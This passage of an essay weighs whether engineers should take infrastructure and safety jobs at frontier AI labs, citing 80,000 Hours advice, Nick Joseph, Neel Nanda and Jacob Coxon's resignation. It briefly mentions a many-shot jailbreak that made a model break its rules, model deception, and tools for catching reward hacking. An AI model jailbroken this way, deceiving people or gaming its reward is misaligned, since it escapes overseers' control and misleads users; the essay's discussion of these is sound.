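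Lab staff and outsiders would disagree even if nobody's judgement were distorted, because engineers who expect to do less harm are more likely to take the jobs. Suppose 100 engineers honestly estimate how much harm they would do by joining a lab, and their estimates vary by chance. If the 50 with the lowest estimates join, everyone inside will think the harm is smaller than everyone outside does, and the truth may well lie in between. Staff who later decide the harm is larger widen the gap by leaving.

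Critics outside the labs have incentives too. Someone who has turned down a high salary, or whose job is to campaign against the labs, would find it painful to conclude that lab work is harmless. Like lab employees, they probably have friends who agree with them. Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours shouldn't rely on researchers whom technology companies pay or fund. That complaint is fair, but excluding those researchers would leave mostly people who have never seen how teams at a lab share software. A commenter on Chughtai's post noted that outside safety researchers often do the same kind of work as labs, so many of the objections apply to them too.

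An engineer who builds infrastructure may have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much her work matters. She can help her case for promotion by saying that the whole company relies on her sampling service, but if a friend asks whether she is speeding up dangerous technology, she may be more comfortable saying that somebody else would have built it anyway. Admissions that go against a person's interest deserve more trust. Carlsmith made one when he said, as he was about to join Anthropic, that its researchers had accelerated capabilities. Expert 3 made another by accepting some capabilities gains from alignment work despite thinking that capabilities research was hastening the end of the world.

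## How career advisers and engineers decide which jobs to take

Engineers have to decide on job offers long before anyone knows how large the spillover is. Many turn to 80,000 Hours, which first reviewed jobs at frontier companies in June 2023 and substantially revised its advice in August 2024. Its rule of thumb in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* is to avoid work "where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI". Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. 80,000 Hours thinks the rule is reasonable while nobody knows how to build such systems safely, but it allows exceptions for work that probably reduces risk overall.

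### Sorting jobs by their aim

80,000 Hours believes that most jobs at frontier AI companies, from sales, HR and communications to designing larger models, mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI closer. It advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about helping it. It recommends jobs in technical safety research and engineering, AI governance, the company's own safety policies, and information security, such as protecting model weights from theft. It guesses that security work does good regardless of how responsible the company is, because a stolen model is dangerous.

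These recommendations are based on a job's purpose. The alignment engineer does technical safety engineering, so 80,000 Hours would recommend her job, and would still recommend it if 300 capabilities researchers began to use her sampling service. Its most relevant remark is that the balance of good and harm depends partly on how widely people share their research, but it gives no test for a safety job whose tools serve the whole company.

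The rule of thumb doesn't settle her case either. It refers to "a" primary effect, and a job can have two. Read strictly, the rule forbids work on the sampling service if faster capabilities research is one of the main effects, even if the safety gain is larger. The exceptions would then permit the work if the safety gain is large enough. To apply the rule or its exceptions, she would need to know which teams will adopt the service and how much time it will save them, and she can't know that when she accepts the offer.

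The advice about what to do after joining is more useful to her. 80,000 Hours tells lab employees to notice when their role changes and to act if it no longer has the effect they wanted. The role can start to change before the first day, as 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles try out for other roles. It also tells them to keep savings, friends and sources of ideas outside the company, so that they can leave if they decide the work is harmful.

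An infrastructure engineer's work can change while her title, team and manager stay the same. For example, most bug reports about the sampling service might come from alignment researchers in January and from product teams in June. She could check the job logs every few months to see whose work she is speeding up.

### Post-training since 2024

80,000 Hours also wrote in 2024 that some capabilities jobs speed up AI more than others. It thought that training larger models on more data contributed most. It considered fine-tuning and building applications less likely to contribute directly, because the next generation of models would depend more on scale, data and better algorithms. It added that post-training still improves products, which attracts investment.

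Nick Joseph, an Anthropic co-founder who runs its pretraining, told 80,000 Hours in May 2024 that pretraining had historically taken much of the computation, "maybe 99% in many cases".

Reinforcement learning has since become another way to scale models up. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone had raised a base model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 also delayed frontier research, which is strong evidence that this stage of training does more than refine a nearly finished model.

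The change matters a lot to anyone who makes training more efficient. Halving the computation used after pretraining saves 0.5% of the total if pretraining takes 99%, but 25% if pretraining and reinforcement learning each take half. The leading companies don't publish the split for their current models, so the true saving could be well below 25%, but it is unlikely to be close to 0.5%.

80,000 Hours had not changed this part of its review by September 2026. Its advice still makes sense for an engineer who adjusts a chatbot's tone or builds an app on a finished model. An engineer who works on large-scale reinforcement learning should treat the job as scaling, the work that 80,000 Hours considers most likely to speed up AI. The alignment engineer should do the same if reinforcement learning runs use her service.

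### The job board

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and its policy is not to list capabilities roles at frontier companies. Its staff do not list a job they think is harmful, even if a conscientious person might do less harm in it than somebody else. They also do not list a job that would do good only if the employee did it badly.

In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, the critic of lab safety research, complained to the staff about several listings at OpenAI and Anthropic. They removed one, for a full-stack software engineer on a human data team, because it looked potentially more focused on capabilities than the advert they had originally received. The job was borderline because human data teams collect the ratings and examples that models learn from, which both alignment researchers and product teams can use. Ellen reported that similar listings for prompt engineers and IT support were still there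 nine months later.

In 2024, after senior safety staff had left OpenAI, the job board narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertises. The person who runs the job board had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, but still thought that preventing its models from leaking was good for the world.

The stricter policy would still let through an advert for the alignment engineer's job. Staff can judge only what a company writes, and an advert usually names the hiring team without listing every other team that will use the software. They removed the human data job because of its wording. A safety job with as much spillover but a more careful description would probably have stayed.

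Some critics wanted much more. One organiser of AI safety groups considered advising people not to rely on 80,000 Hours until it put warnings on the listings, which at that point linked to its review. Someone else in the same discussion guessed that an OpenAI job labelled "safety" had about a 25% chance of doing more to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. Others thought this too pessimistic because the full adverts make it fairly clear which jobs concern catastrophic risks. A later critic argued that nobody has shown that superintelligent AI can be aligned, so 80,000 Hours should warn talented young people away from the whole industry. That argument applies regardless of which teams share tools.

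### Joining to gain skills

People also give career capital as a reason for taking a lab job. In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought career capital could matter more than direct impact early in a career, but was wary of people using it to justify harmful work.

Joseph is sceptical, even though he hires engineers for capabilities work. He told 80,000 Hours that people in most fields have their greatest effect late in their careers, but AI is growing so fast that the best time is now. He guessed that tens of people worked on large language models in 2021 and thousands in 2024, so each person's share had shrunk. The field is also young enough that newcomers can contribute without years of study. If somebody expects AGI in five years, two years of preparation would use up much of the remaining time.

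Ben Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, took a position between these two in May 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he said that career capital matters less as timelines shorten, but that most people should still plan at least five to ten years ahead. He estimated that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in roughly four or five years, so it would be worthwhile even for someone with only five years.

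That slightly overstates the return on training. Someone who trains for one year and then works for four at 1.2 times her old rate does 4.8 years' worth of work, compared with five if she had skipped the training. To break even within five years, she has to become 25% more productive. Todd thinks people can often gain more than 20%, for instance by retraining in machine learning, so his conclusion may well still hold. But if she spends the training year making a lab's models cheaper to train, she also has to make up for any harm that work does.

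80,000 Hours now also advises people who have already taken these jobs. Its 2026 page *What should you do next?* invites current and future staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, to consider how they could use their position. It argues that they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained commitments from it. It also cites Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both left OpenAI. Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project.

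Leung and Kokotajlo worked on governance and policy, so their careers are limited evidence of what an infrastructure engineer could do. But she knows things they probably didn't, such as how a lab's clusters and monitoring work in practice. A government institute that tests models, or a non-profit that audits them, could make good use of that knowledge.

### Neel Nanda on useful safety work

Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that safety work that doesn't advance capabilities at all is probably bad safety work, because its purpose is to get models to do what people want, and customers will pay for that too. He would ask whether a project advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general. In his view, a project that advances both a lot might be excellent.

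Nanda thinks companies can miss safety work even when it would be commercially useful, because large companies have hardly anyone whose only job is to look for missed opportunities. He once had the opposite intuition, based on financial markets, where someone has usually taken an easy profit already, but he now thinks it is badly wrong. Large companies tend to fix a problem once it becomes urgent, usually by adding training data that corrects the behaviour. Nanda doubts this would work for deception, and he wants safety teams to have better methods ready beforehand.

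If Nanda is right, a safety team's tools would often have taken longer to appear without that team than the usual arguments about replaceability suggest. This increases both the good and the harm the tools do.

Nanda also described a real counterpart to the alignment engineer. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team had recently set up a small engineering team, run by Vikrant Varma, to speed up everyone's research. Nanda thinks it has been very effective, because a small team with unusual needs can gain a lot from software made for it, even at a mature technology company. Other teams may have little use for such software for the same reason. (He was also recruiting for the team, and encouraged good engineers at Google to email him even if they knew nothing about machine learning.)

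His experience with products suggests that code doesn't spread through a large company by itself. Many teams depend on the code that serves a model to users, so when someone adds to it, colleagues have to check that nothing breaks. A separate classifier that only reads the model's text meets less resistance. It also helps to bring finished code instead of asking a busy engineer to write it. The alignment engineer's sampling service will therefore spread much further if she polishes it and offers to connect it to other teams' systems than if she leaves it as a tool for her own group.

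Nanda would like every frontier lab to have an excellent safety team, including labs whose leaders care less about safety. But he thinks people should join those labs only if they can find their way around an organisation, spot opportunities, work happily with people they disagree with, and think independently. He finds it hard to hold a very different view from the people around him, and advises people who share this difficulty to go elsewhere.

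### Nick Joseph's questions for applicants

Joseph told 80,000 Hours that people considering capabilities work should ask staff at the lab how that work leads to a better outcome, then find out whether the lab's safety team and outside safety researchers agree. Finally, he said, they should look at the lab's record and governance and ask themselves whether they are confident the lab will stick to its plan for the next five years.

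He judges his own work by asking what would happen if Anthropic dissolved and everyone went to its competitors. He doubts that the other labs would slow down or become much more careful. He also rejects the idea that capabilities and safety are separate tracks in a race, because some safety research needs more capable models. For example, one of Anthropic's safety teams found that people could get a model to break its rules by filling a very long prompt with examples, which nobody could have tested on a model that accepts only short prompts.

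By Joseph's standard, a shared tool doesn't have to help safety more than capabilities, as long as the world is better off when Anthropic has better models.

Joseph also gave an example of safety researchers moving to capabilities work. Before Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, his team had no one to spare for a critical research project. At a staff retreat, he asked Ethan Perez, one of the company's safety leads, for help, and Perez and most of his team spent the next two weeks on the project. Joseph found this reassuring because it showed that the safety team also wanted Anthropic to stay at the frontier. An applicant who shares Zvi Mowshowitz's fear that safety jobs can turn into capabilities work might find it alarming. Either way, safety research lost two weeks of most of a team's time, and requests like this are hardest to refuse when colleagues badly need help, as they did here.

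Joseph told the interviewer that there was no work at Anthropic he would be wary of at the time. If he thought a project was bad for the world, he would write down his case and discuss it with the person responsible. He said that just opting out would achieve little because someone else would do the work.

Joseph remarks that when experiments of some type are slow to run, researchers drift to easier ones, and that an engineer who makes the slow ones easy can open up that line of research to many others. This suggests that an engineer who builds a shared platform influences what people study as well as how fast they work. If she makes it simple to test a model for deception, more researchers may do so.

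### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had the kind of job that the rule against acceleration is meant to exclude. He was a researcher for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that his main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. He also criticised the competition between the two companies, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

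Coxon considers the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains, though he did not claim that the work is fake. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and he is leaving the industry. He objects to what the companies are trying to build and how fast, so moving to another team wouldn't have resolved his objection. In effect, he had stopped believing what Joseph asks applicants to check in the last question.

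He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore no longer gains if Anthropic's value rises, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt. His departure also shows how expensive it can be to follow the advice to be ready to quit.

### Four jobs compared

Together, these advisers suggest four questions about any infrastructure job. Who will use the system? Does it remove a bottleneck to scaling? Would the company soon have the system anyway? Could the engineer refuse a move to other work? This table applies the questions to invented jobs, with answers an applicant might plausibly find.

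| Job | Main users | Removes a bottleneck to scaling? | Would soon exist anyway? | Could she refuse a move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for an interpretability team | Interpretability researchers | No, unless training teams adopt it | Probably not | Perhaps, but other teams will want her skills |
| Reinforcement learning platform | Alignment and post-training teams | Yes | The basic platform would | Hardly, since the job already includes capabilities work |
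| Evaluation platform | Safety and product teams | Only slightly | The product tests would | Perhaps, if safety tests have fixed deadlines |
| Training efficiency at a trusted company | Teams that train models | Yes | Much of it would | A move to safety might be welcome |

The interpretability job is the least controversial. A large model might represent each token with 10,000 numbers at every layer. At two bytes per number, recording a single layer for a billion tokens takes about 20 terabytes, so the team needs special storage, and product teams have little reason to keep such records. 80,000 Hours would recommend the job, Nanda would probably see it as helping safety more than capabilities, and Mowshowitz could accept it if the team does real safety work. Ellen would object because he thinks such research makes labs look safer than they are. The main risk is that a manager may want to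 borrow the engineer for training teams, which also need people who can move huge amounts of data.

The advisers would disagree most about the reinforcement learning platform. The engineer would write the same code whichever team advertised the job, but an alignment team's posting would look like the safety engineering that 80,000 Hours recommends, and a post-training team's would look like work to avoid. If alignment researchers accounted for a tenth of the platform's use and the post-training team for the rest, a general speed-up would save the post-training team nine hours for every hour it saved the alignment researchers. Mowshowitz would probably call that capabilities work, while Joseph would want to know whether the company makes good use of better models.

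Given Nanda's question, one compromise is for the engineer to take the job if she can spend most of her time on tools for catching reward hacking and for comparing how two training methods affect honesty. The company may not build good versions of these without her, but it will build a fast platform either way because it needs one to train a competitive model. The job could then do more for safety than for capabilities. She should get her manager's agreement before she starts, because the post-training team will have more requests and tighter deadlines.

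An evaluation platform does less to speed up training, although product teams benefit from finding out sooner whether a change worked. Nanda exempts evaluations from his demand that safety work make models more useful, because they do good in a different way. Their value depends largely on whether anyone acts on the results, so an applicant could ask for an example of a safety test that delayed a release or led the company to change a model. If nobody can think of one, the product tests may be the only part of the platform that matters. The company would build those tests anyway, but it might not build secure sandboxes for testing dangerous abilities.

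Jobs in training efficiency fail the rule of thumb most clearly, so the case for taking one depends on trust in the company. Joseph said that using chips efficiently can be "a huge multiplier" on a company's computing power. He would tell an applicant to take the job if his questions about the company have good answers. 80,000 Hours would agree only if the applicant trusts the leadership a great deal. It also warns her that employees believe in their company partly because the company selects people who do, and suggests looking for actions that require the company to sacrifice something, instead of statements. Mowshowitz would turn the job down even at a company he liked, because he prefers fixed limits to trusting any organisation.

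Outsiders can't easily find out whether an engineer could refuse a move to other work. In the 2024 argument about OpenAI's listings, one participant said that people who had joined to research catastrophic risks had basically not ended up in other work against their will. Another had heard that safety staff were under strong pressure to make their research useful for products. A third thought the pressure works through a series of small requests, each of which seems close enough to safety to accept, and that a new employee can refuse only so many times before she loses the job. On a shared platform, a request can be as small as a single bug report. An applicant could ask former team members what they worked on in their final months.

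Being able to quit protects her less in the efficiency job than in the others. If she loses faith in the company after two years, as Coxon did, she can leave, but the company keeps using her code to train models.
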